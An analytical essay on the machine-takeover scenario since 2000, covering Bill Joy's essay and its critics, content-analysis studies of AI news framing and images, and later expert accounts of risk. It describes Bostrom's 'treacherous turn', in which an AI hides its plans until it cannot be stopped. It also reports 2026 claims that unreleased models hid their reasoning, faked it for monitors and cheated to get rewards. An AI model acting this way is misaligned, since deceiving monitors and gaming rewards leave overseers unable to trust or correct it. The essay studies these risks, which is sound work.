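# The "robots take over from humans" scenario since 2000, and the case that its framing misleads

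## The takeover scenario as it was put in 2000

In the takeover scenario, intelligent machines act as a separate side and take control of the world from humans. In the usual telling, people build machines to do their work, but the machines become smarter than their makers and stop taking orders. By then nobody can switch them off, and they enslave humanity, wipe it out, or run the world without consulting it. Novelists and film-makers have used the plot for about a century. Some scientists also predict that it will happen, and since about 2000 reporters have repeatedly asked people who build robots whether robots will take over from humans.

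The word "robot" comes from a takeover story, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in January 1921. It derives from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and blood, and they rise against the people who own them. In *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, the technology analyst John Jordan traces the same figure, the slave who may turn on his maker, through the twentieth century to *The Terminator*.

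In the late 1990s researchers began to make such predictions in earnest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec independently published books in 1999 predicting that computers would outstrip people in the coming century. Stanford University hosted a public debate on the prediction in April 2000. The Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. In Britain Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was warning newspapers that computers might conquer the world within a lifetime. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) reports his estimate that machines would match the human brain in twenty to thirty years, and his proposal to connect brains to computers so that people could keep up. He had taken a small first step in August 1998, when he wore a glass capsule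 of electronics under the skin of his arm for nine days. It opened doors, turned on lights and prompted his office to greet him by name.

### Bill Joy's essay

The alarm reached a wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank or an enemy of technology, because he had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. Karin (2000), who directed the American supercomputing partnership NPACI, remarked in July on the "buzz" around the article and on Joy's appearance on CNN.

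Joy dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over, and the two resumed an argument from a conference panel they had just been on. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected treat them as a near prospect. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his book, and after reading it Joy was convinced that it understated the dangers. Two other things he read worried him more: a passage on how people might drift into dependence on machines, and Moravec's forecast that robot industries would price humans out of existence.

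Joy thought the new danger was self-replication, because the products of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) and robotics might all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot or engineered microbe that copies itself goes on spreading after the first mistake. He knew this pattern from computer networks, where a runaway program at worst takes down a machine or a service, but the damage could be far greater in the physical world. He also argued that a small group, or one person, might be able to set off a catastrophe. Nuclear bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit.

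Joy gave 2030 as the date for intelligent robots, basing it on Moore's law. This is the projection that computing speed doubles at a steady rate, every eighteen months in the version that Andrew Smith (2001), in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, heard at the chip maker Intel. Joy had expected the law to fail around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics, where single molecules serve as circuit elements, persuaded him that it could hold for another thirty years. Thirty years contain twenty doublings, and $2^{20}$ is a little over a million, which agrees with Joy's estimate that the machines of 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind, and that it would then be a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself.

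The weakest step in this argument is the move from computing power to intelligence. Joy did not say what program would run on the faster machines, and he admitted that designing software and microprocessors had never felt to him like designing an intelligent machine. Justin Rattner, who headed Intel's microprocessor research, told Smith that nobody knew how much computing power intelligence would take, though he too thought the day was foreseeable. Joy's experience with software still worried him. He had spent his career trying to make programs reliable, with limited success, and concluded that engineers overestimate their own designs and that the future would probably turn out worse than the enthusiasts expected.

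Joy also distinguished two "dreams of robotics". In the first, intelligent machines do our work while we live in leisure. In the second, we gradually replace ourselves with our machines, moving our minds into them and becoming nearly immortal. He saw an early sign of the second in the implanted electronics on the cover of Wired's February issue. In *Cyborg 1.0*, published in that issue, Warwick (2000) described his own chip implant and called his being born human "an accident of fate".

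The dream of leisure ends with a robot species that humans may not survive meeting. In the dream of self-replacement, people take every step themselves, with no enemy involved, and Joy fears that the result will not be human in any sense we understand. Warwick recommended this merger as a way to avoid losing, but Joy considers it another way to lose.

He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. His model was the abandonment of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty. He conceded that inspection would be harder this time, because the commercial and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and that companies would lose some secrecy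 and citizens some privacy. For the size of the danger he relied on other people's estimates. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Leslie's figure covers every cause of extinction, and Leslie told Smith that global warming and biological warfare worried him more immediately than very intelligent computers did.

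### Hillis's answer, and the quarrel that followed

Still undecided, Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he trusted above anyone's. Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, which built a very powerful parallel supercomputer, and had started a foundation to build a clock that would run for 10,000 years. Joy described the passages that disturbed him, and Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

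That is all Joy reports of Hillis's reply. Hillis was responding to Kurzweil's picture of people merging with robots, and he did not address a self-copying machine that escapes. Getting used to a change also doesn't make it good. Elsewhere in the essay, Joy warns that a series of small advances, each sensible by itself, can add up to great power and great danger. He does not aim this at Hillis, but it is a reason not to take comfort from gradual change. Still, Hillis changed the scenario by removing the day on which anyone takes over and the moment when a person would have to decide whether to resist.

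Most of the replies in print disputed Joy's forecast or his remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were coming anyway and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared Joy's essay to predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected the apocalypse. Raj Reddy, the founder of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, did not expect society to spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities and, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, said that none of the predictions would come true. Rattner said that Joy had seen *The Matrix* too many times. By contrast, Moravec was amused by Joy's alarm. He told Smith that Joy had finally accepted that such machines were possible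 and had then panicked. Moravec himself regarded robots as humanity's descendants and thought that people should bow out gracefully.

In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly examined the title of the Stanford debate word by word. He objected to "replace", arguing that new species rarely push out old ones. They mostly fill gaps and build on what is already there, and most extinctions come from causes such as climate change or comets. He therefore thought humans were far more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear. Kelly was arguing by analogy, and Moravec had drawn the opposite lesson from natural history.

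Reporters always asked Rodney Brooks, then director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether smart robots would decide that people were useless and take over. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, a short piece for the website Edge, Brooks (2000) answered that this would never happen, because there would be no separate "us" for the robots to take over from.

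### Frame, agent, integration

Brooks was objecting to a frame, which is a way of presenting a subject that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what people should do about it. In the reporters' question, the problem is a loss of power, the robots cause it by turning against people, and the natural response is to stop the robots. For Joy, the problem was self-replication. He blamed scientists and companies that press on regardless, and he wanted them to give up some research. Warwick saw the same problem as the reporters but proposed surgery as the response. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about what to fear.

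An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions. People, companies and governments are agents, and a machine can be one too, even without an inner life. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and its lack of feelings would not reassure anyone it was chasing. Searle's objection in the hotel bar therefore does little to answer the fear of a robot species, since robots without consciousness could still act against people. It is a stronger objection to the dream of self-replacement, because if machines cannot be conscious, a person who moved into one would cease to exist.

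In gradual integration, the alternative Hillis and Brooks had in mind, humans and machines grow together in small steps. It comes in three forms, and writers often switch between them without distinguishing them.

Bodily merger is integration through implants, prostheses or changes to the body. The familiar example is the cochlear implant, which lets deaf people hear by feeding sound to the nerves electronically. In 2000, Brooks could already point to thousands of people who had one.

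In cognitive extension, a tool outside the body does part of a person's thinking, without changing the body. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, the cognitive scientist Andy Clark (2000) borrows the example of multiplying 667 by 999. Few people can do this in their heads. With pencil and paper, they multiply 9 by 7, write the result down, go on to 9 by 6, and so solve a hard problem as a series of easy ones while the paper stores the intermediate results. Clark had no implants and did not wear glasses, but he described himself as increasingly a cyborg because of such habits.

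Institutional dependence means that firms, states and services come to rely on machine decisions. For example, a bank might let a program judge loan applications, with clerks checking the results at first. Later the bank dismisses the clerks because the program is faster and makes fewer mistakes, and after a few years it cannot lend without the program. This example was plausible in 2000, since Moravec told Smith that computers could already do the work of 10,000 clerks.

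These are different relations between people and machines, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, someone with a cochlear implant has gained a sense, while an applicant whom a bank's program turns down has not merged with a machine and may not even know that a program made the decision.

### Four charges against the scenario

Critics who call the takeover scenario misleading have made at least four complaints. One is that it places the danger in robot bodies. Journalists illustrate articles on AI with armed metal figures, but the Future of Life Institute points out that a program with an internet connection could do harm without a body, for instance by paying or manipulating people to act for it. The robot bodies may owe more to film and television than to the technology. Both need something to show, and the simplest way to put an artificial mind into a human drama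 is to have an actor play it, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on workshops with more than 150 experts.

Another complaint is that the scenario makes the machines malicious. Čapek's rebel leader says he wants to be master over others, and later machine villains have tended to want the same. The Future of Life Institute thinks the real worry is competence: a very capable machine with goals that differ from ours could ruin us without any ill will, much as people who build a dam can drown the ants on the site without hating them. The institute makes both complaints to defend the warning, which does not depend on machines having metal bodies or hating people.

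Critics also fault the scenario for placing the danger in a sudden event. Joy thought a breakthrough to self-replication might come as suddenly as the news of the first cloned mammal. Leslie, by contrast, told Smith that machines were more likely to take over with our tacit or explicit blessing than against our wishes. A takeover with our blessing would involve no revolt for anyone to notice. Even *R.U.R.* includes a slower catastrophe. Jordan notes that its humans are doomed before the uprising begins because they have lost the ability to reproduce. But even a slow transfer of control would mean that one party loses what another gains.

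The remaining objection, and the main subject here, is that the scenario assumes a contest between two separate sides. It goes deeper than the complaints about bodies, malice and suddenness, which still leave humans facing an opponent. If Brooks is right, there is no opponent, so it is a mistake to ask who will win. The Royal Society report suggests that storytellers would supply two sides whether or not the world contains them, because audiences find conflict engaging and a future in which nothing goes wrong dull. That explains the plot's popularity without showing it to be false. The objection may also apply to one form of integration but not another. It is hard to say where a person ends and her cochlear implant begins, but the bank's program, which controls the money, is still separate from the applicant it refuses.

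## How often news stories and pictures show a machine takeover

Critics complain that press coverage of AI is full of Terminators. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) collect several versions of this complaint in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*. Better Images of AI, a London non-profit that commissions less clichéd pictures, points out that anyone who searches for "AI images" will notice a pattern. Another critic says that illustrating an article on language models, the programs behind chatbots, with a robot is like illustrating an article on apples with a photograph of a pear.

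Researchers can check the complaint by content analysis, which means defining categories, having people or software apply them to every article or picture in a sample, and counting the results. They have mostly counted related subjects rather than the takeover scenario itself: loss of control over AI, killer robots, "existential risk" (broadly, a threat to humanity's survival) and pictures of humanoid robots. A story can include any of these without containing a takeover.

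### Newspapers before ChatGPT

The longest record covers the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles, from January 1986 to mid-2016, and found just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and ticked which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed. One of the fears was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems, with the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the machine enemy in the Terminator films, as examples.

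The fear of losing control of AI appeared 231 times in thirty years, in under 3 percent of the paragraphs. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and the number of AI articles rose steeply from 2009.

The count of 231 is probably too high, because a paragraph counted if only one of its three readers marked it as expressing the concern. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it included did not express the concern. Requiring two readers to agree removed these errors but missed 41 percent of the real cases. If the same error rate holds for loss of control, the true number is nearer 190. The category also includes concerns closer to institutional dependence than to a machine revolt. For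 example, a 2009 article they quote describes computer scientists debating the loss of human control over systems that carry "a growing share of society's workload", including phone calls with customers.

Unusually, Fast and Horvitz also looked for the alternative to a takeover, in which humans merge with AI. They recorded good mergers, such as robotic limbs, separately from bad ones, such as cyborg soldiers. The newspaper's own subject tags are weak evidence that stories of both takeover and merging were in circulation. The tags most closely tied to AI articles between 2010 and 2015 include "doomsday" and "prostheses", along with "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning". In the years just after Bill Joy's essay, they included nanotechnology, longevity and vacuum cleaners. The tie between AI and the tag "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before reporters were asking Rodney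 Brooks about robot takeovers.

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied coverage in five newspapers, including USA Today, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. They randomly selected 399 of the 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between January 2009 and September 2018, keeping each newspaper and year in proportion, and trained three graduate students to code them. Business was the main topic of 143 articles, or about 36 percent. Threats were the main topic of 34, or 8.5 percent, and science fiction of 15, or just under 4 percent.

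The students also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit, on a three-point scale. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, invasions of privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence and runaway technology scored low. A regular reader of these newspapers would therefore have come across the idea that AI might end humanity, but seldom an explanation of how. The study does not separate a takeover from other threats. It is also not fully independent of Fast and Horvitz, because the New York Times published 1,475 of the 2,485 articles.

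The share was much smaller in a study that counted far more articles. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 7 million articles that American outlets published from 2012 to 2020. Of the 125,567 that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of four frames.

| Frame | What it describes | Articles | Share of AI articles | Share of framed articles |
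|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.4% | 53% |
| World Without Work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 0.5% | 21% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating great wealth | 670 | 0.5% | 21% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 0.4% | 15% |

The last column adds up to more than 100 percent because some articles used two frames. The Killer Robots frame was nearly as common as Competition in 2015, when a campaign to ban killer robots was active in the media. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, with 96 articles, or 0.2 percent of that year's AI coverage.

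These 480 articles are only a rough measure of takeover stories, because the frame concerns autonomous weapons, and a weapon that picks its own targets may still serve the army that launched it. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if it mentioned AI together with a term such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war", "human control", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk". The search would therefore have caught some takeover stories without weapons, as well as reports on arms-control talks that describe no machine rebellion. The team left out "terminator" because it produced too many false matches, but the word still appeared in 71 of the killer-robot articles, about one in seven.

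The figure of 0.4 percent also depends heavily on what counts as news. It covers everything that outlets put out about AI, including press releases, so it is a poor guide to what a newspaper reader saw. Three services that distribute press releases supplied 43 percent of the AI articles, and a company announcing a product has no reason to mention killer robots. PR Newswire, the largest, carried 28 percent of the AI articles but only 27 of the killer-robot articles, a rate below one in a thousand. The New York Times carried roughly 3,800 AI articles, about 3 percent of the total. Of those, 121 were killer-robot articles, a rate of about 3 percent, which is some eight times the average.

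The keyword search also missed articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 and found six (2.4 percent) that used a frame the search had overlooked. At that rate, the search would have missed about 3,000 of the 125,567 articles, nearly as many as it found, though the researchers treated six as a small number. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and they might belong to any of the four frames, so the killer-robot total could be almost right or far too low.

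### Coverage after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles about AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight American, five British and five Indian. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

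The researchers ran every sentence that mentioned AI through software that labels the kind of situation described and each participant's role in it. For example, it would label a sentence about artists warning against AI images as a warning, with the artists as speakers. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Such a label doesn't necessarily indicate alarm about AI, because the labels include theft, arrest and lying, so a report on a fraudster counts the same as a report on human extinction.

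To find out what the dangers were, two coders each read 400 randomly chosen danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. In the remaining sentences AI was neutral or helped against the danger, as when a program detects a disease. Much of the increase came from particular misuses such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. But very broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the sentences by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Chuan and colleagues had found the same vagueness earlier, and it now appeared in a larger share of the coverage. Sentences about unspecified threats don't describe a takeover, although a reader may well imagine one.

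By contrast, sentences that describe AI as human-like, saying it thinks, knows, believes or speaks, fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent of the total. Before the launch, more than a fifth of them repeated one cliché, in which a website shows what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Afterwards reporters more often wrote that "AI said" something, because they were quoting chatbots. Neither usage suggests that AI has ambitions. The coders agreed less often on this category, matching on only about 60 to 65 percent of sentences. The coder trained in computer science tended to see technical terms where the coder trained in social science saw anthropomorphism.

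Ryazanov and colleagues also counted articles that mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Their share of articles about AI stayed at about 1.9 percent, but their number rose from 15 to 100, so people who read the news in general were far more likely to come across the idea. The study leaves out newspapers behind paywalls, including the New York Times, and sentences that refer to AI only as "it". It also can't show that ChatGPT caused the changes, since image generators were already attracting attention in the summer of 2022.

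Headlines may differ from full articles because editors write them to attract clicks. In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) examined 1,682 headlines from the same twelve months, published by ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features. Some concern the machine's role, such as whether AI is the grammatical subject and whether it takes a verb normally used for people. Others are marks of clickbait, such as questions and words that address the reader. For one feature, they asked a language model whether the headline showed AI as something that "can uprise and escape human control" or as one of three other kinds of threat.

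The index rose by 10.59 percent after the launch. It fell by 6.82 percent in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.41 percent in the five regional ones, several of which had hardly covered AI before. Regional headlines more often presented AI as acting, used human verbs for it and mentioned negative scenarios. These features are close to the assumption Brooks objected to, since a headline in which AI acts by itself leaves out the people who built it and use it. But the index also rises when headlines contain more questions or name fewer places, and Sanguinetti and Palomo do not report uprisings separately, so their result concerns headline style more than the takeover plot.

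In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closer to counting takeover stories, and cover more of the world. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to summarise every harm each article reported. Their category of existential risk covers human extinction, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24 percent of the 16,312 that reported any harm and about 2.8 percent of the full set. Of the articles that reported any harm, 50.6 percent reported societal harms such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent reported legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

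The share varied by region and by the outlet's politics. In Europe and the Middle East it was 9 percent of the articles reporting harm. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. All these numbers depend on how well the language model sorted the articles. When Allaham and colleagues tested it against 1,060 summaries that two of them had sorted by hand, it did poorly on several categories, so they kept only the six in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from getting about three quarters of the articles they wanted, and they had none from Latin America.

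In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) found existential risk to be more prominent than in the worldwide count. The study covers 240 British articles from March to December 2023, all with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in the headline or opening. Misinformation and existential threat were the two main concerns. This is compatible with the worldwide count, because the British sample is small, covers a narrower subject, and comes from a year when newspapers were reporting experts' warnings about extinction. Words that made AI seem human appeared in 14.6 percent of the articles, and words that made it seem revolutionary in 63.8 percent. Graves-Sandriman compiled word lists from a close reading of 20 articles, searched for the words in all 240, then checked each match in context and discarded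 those that the article negated or questioned. Without that last step, an article saying that robots will not take over would count as a takeover story. But one person did all the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

On social media, words about a machine takeover form a distinct group. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. Their software grouped words used in similar contexts into clusters. One cluster from the tweets centres on "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", and another contains "terminator" and "robocop". Vacuum cleaners, banking and cancer have equally distinct clusters, and a cluster forms whether people use the words in earnest, as a joke or to advertise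 a film. In the newspapers, a cluster about jobs contains "replace" and "displacing" as well as "work alongside", so journalists used the language of rivalry and partnership in similar contexts.

### The robots in the pictures

The original complaint was mainly about images, for which there is less evidence. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues collected every illustrated article with artificial intelligence in its headline or subtitle that six German quality newspapers and magazines published in 2019 and from November 2022 to October 2023. The articles contained 818 images, 150 from the first period and 668 from the second. Three coders listed the objects in each image.

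People were the most common object in both periods, at 44 and 45 percent, and were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16 percent of the objects to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. Of the 67 robots in the later period, 97 percent were humanoid, compared with 80 percent in 2019, but at most one in ten of the German newspapers' pictures had a robot in it. Only 8 percent of the later articles on generative AI, where robots plainly do not belong, had one. The number of robots still roughly doubled, from about 35 to 67, because there were many more pictures.

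The coders recorded what an image contained but not whether it looked threatening, so a robot with a rifle counts the same as one serving coffee, and the count of robot pictures doesn't show how many suggest a takeover. The study also covered only six German quality titles, so its results can't be generalized to tabloids, websites or other countries. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite an automated study with the opposite result, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common from 2015 to 2019. They point out, though, that it does not name all its outlets or explain its coding in detail. They also cite a comparison that agrees with their finding, in which people appeared in 72 percent of the AI images in the New York Times and 85 percent of those in China Daily. The complaint about search engines may still be right, because searches turn up different pictures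 from the ones newspapers choose to print.

### How a rare story can still have influence

The themes closest to a machine takeover usually make up a few percent of news articles' coverage of AI, so the claim that the press is full of Terminators is wrong about the average article. The takeover story may still have influence.

A small share of a large total can reach many people. In the sample that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, articles with a danger label rose from about 50 to about 377 a month, although their share rose by only seven percentage points. Who reads the articles also matters. A quarter of the killer-robot articles in the Georgetown count appeared in the New York Times, which an official or an editor is more likely to read than a press release. Pictures can also affect readers more than text does. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues review research showing that people take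 in images quickly and remember them easily, and that when a picture and its article suggest different things, the picture often has the stronger influence.

Anthis and colleagues also use the sociological idea of "resonance". A frame spreads and lasts if it fits what people have already experienced or inherited from their culture, and plays and films have shown audiences the takeover scenario for a century. A journalist who writes that an AI system has "gone rogue" does not need to explain the scenario. Counts of newspaper articles leave out films, where most people may have learned it.

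People who reject the takeover story can also use it. In what sociologists call a framing contest, rival groups each try to establish their own account of an issue, and one tactic is to discredit opponents by tying them to an extreme case. Justin Rattner's remark about Joy and *The Matrix* worked this way, since Joy's argument did not depend on a war with machines. A takeover story that few people tell seriously could therefore still crowd out discussion of slower dangers.

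All this shows only that a rare frame could be influential. To find out whether the takeover frame is, researchers would need to measure how many people saw each story and for how long, in films and on social media as well as in newspapers. They could ask people an open question about what comes to mind when they hear of AI, and where they got the idea. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether their fears grew before or after they saw such stories, since anxious people may seek the stories out. Experiments that assign stories at random can test more directly whether the stories cause the fears. To study influence on policy, researchers could trace the wording into speeches and bills, and check whether the proposed remedies fit a machine revolt or some other problem.

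It would also help to record whether the machine in each story acts as a separate party, whether control passes suddenly or slowly, and whether the writer endorses the prospect, doubts it or laughs at it. It would be just as useful to count how often journalists set people and machines against each other in stories without a takeover. The World Without Work frame does this by definition, because it describes AI that replaces human labour rather than adding to it, and it was more common than Killer Robots. Brooks's objection applies to those articles too, so counting only revolts would understate how widespread the assumption of two sides is.

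## How experts have stated the scenario, and what their critics say

In 2000 Bill Joy feared robots as a rival species, and Hans Moravec welcomed them as humanity's descendants. Most experts who have restated the scenario since then have left out the robots. They describe software that harms people while pursuing a goal its makers chose badly or never chose, not because it wants to rule anyone. They differ on who the opposing parties are, what the machine's goal is and how quickly people lose control.

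### From a rival species to a badly chosen goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute warned against anthropomorphism, ascribing human motives or feelings to things that are not human. He asks readers to picture a space containing every possible mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space because their brains were nearly identical, even though their minds seem very different. An artificial mind could be far from both, and might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making paperclips. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with simple goals like these than one with human-like values.

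Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. There are minor exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal, including one that respects people.

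Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor and which can best do so by turning him into "a grinning idiot". It goes ahead if it is already too powerful to stop, but if it is still weak it may hide the plan until nobody can resist. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". The takeover would seem sudden to the people involved, however long the machine had prepared for it. The idea also makes the forecast hard to test, because a machine that behaves well for years could be harmless or could be waiting.

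Self-improvement is another reason to expect speed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would then be better at improving it, and so on. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, therefore thought that control might pass from humans to machines quite suddenly. None of this requires a robot, and Bostrom notes that software can switch bodies or copy itself, so it need not care about any particular body. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, introduced Bostrom's book with a machine that "just wants more paper clips" instead of an evil robot overlord.

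Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explains the problem of badly chosen goals through King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Russell also compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on human decisions for their survival, even though people did not have to hate them to gain that power. The comparison again presents AI as a rival species, though not a hateful one. It also leaves out the important fact that gorillas did not design human beings, sell them or put them to work.

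### From the 2023 letters to the end of 2026

In 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories did not say what would motivate these minds or when they might replace us. Kevin Kelly had objected to the same word, "replace", in the title of the Stanford debate.

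The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, followed with a single sentence asking world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not describe a machine takeover. People could sign it because they feared a superintelligence, or because they feared someone would use AI to design a deadly virus. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures, but it also means the list of signatories does not show how many experts expect machines to take over. According to Bareis and colleagues, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023.

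Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. They expect a superintelligent AI to understand perfectly well what people want and not to care. Its own aims would be a strange by-product of its training, and people would die as a side effect or because their deaths were useful. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, they reject two common pictures of such an AI. In one, it resents its unpaid work and takes revenge. In the other, it carries out an order blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that people wanted something else.

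This differs from the story of King Midas, who got into trouble because of how he worded his wish. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, wording the goal more carefully would not help, because training may produce a machine with a different aim.

By late 2026 heads of government were discussing loss of control. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he fears that AI that improves itself without human direction would be a "tipping point", after which nobody could guarantee control. He wants the G20 countries to agree on human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s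 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as believing that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee it, while remaining "highly uncertain".

Burnham also said that elected governments should shape the future of AI, which raises the question of which humans should keep control. President Trump, by contrast, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

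A week before Burnham's appearance, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning, or written out a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Mills gives a more modest explanation. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating.

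Mills's sources are anonymous, and they describe tests that outsiders cannot examine. Some of them think the problem can be fixed, but others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

| Statement | Parties | What the machine is after | How fast control passes | Robots needed? |
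|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Humans and a robot species | Copies of itself | Perhaps suddenly, from about 2030 | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans and a superintelligent AI | Almost anything, such as paperclips | Perhaps suddenly, after a spell of good behaviour | No |
| Russell's gorillas | Humans and more intelligent machines | A goal that people specified badly | Not stated | No |
| Open letter, 2023 | Humans and "nonhuman minds" | Not stated | "Eventually" | No |
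| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |
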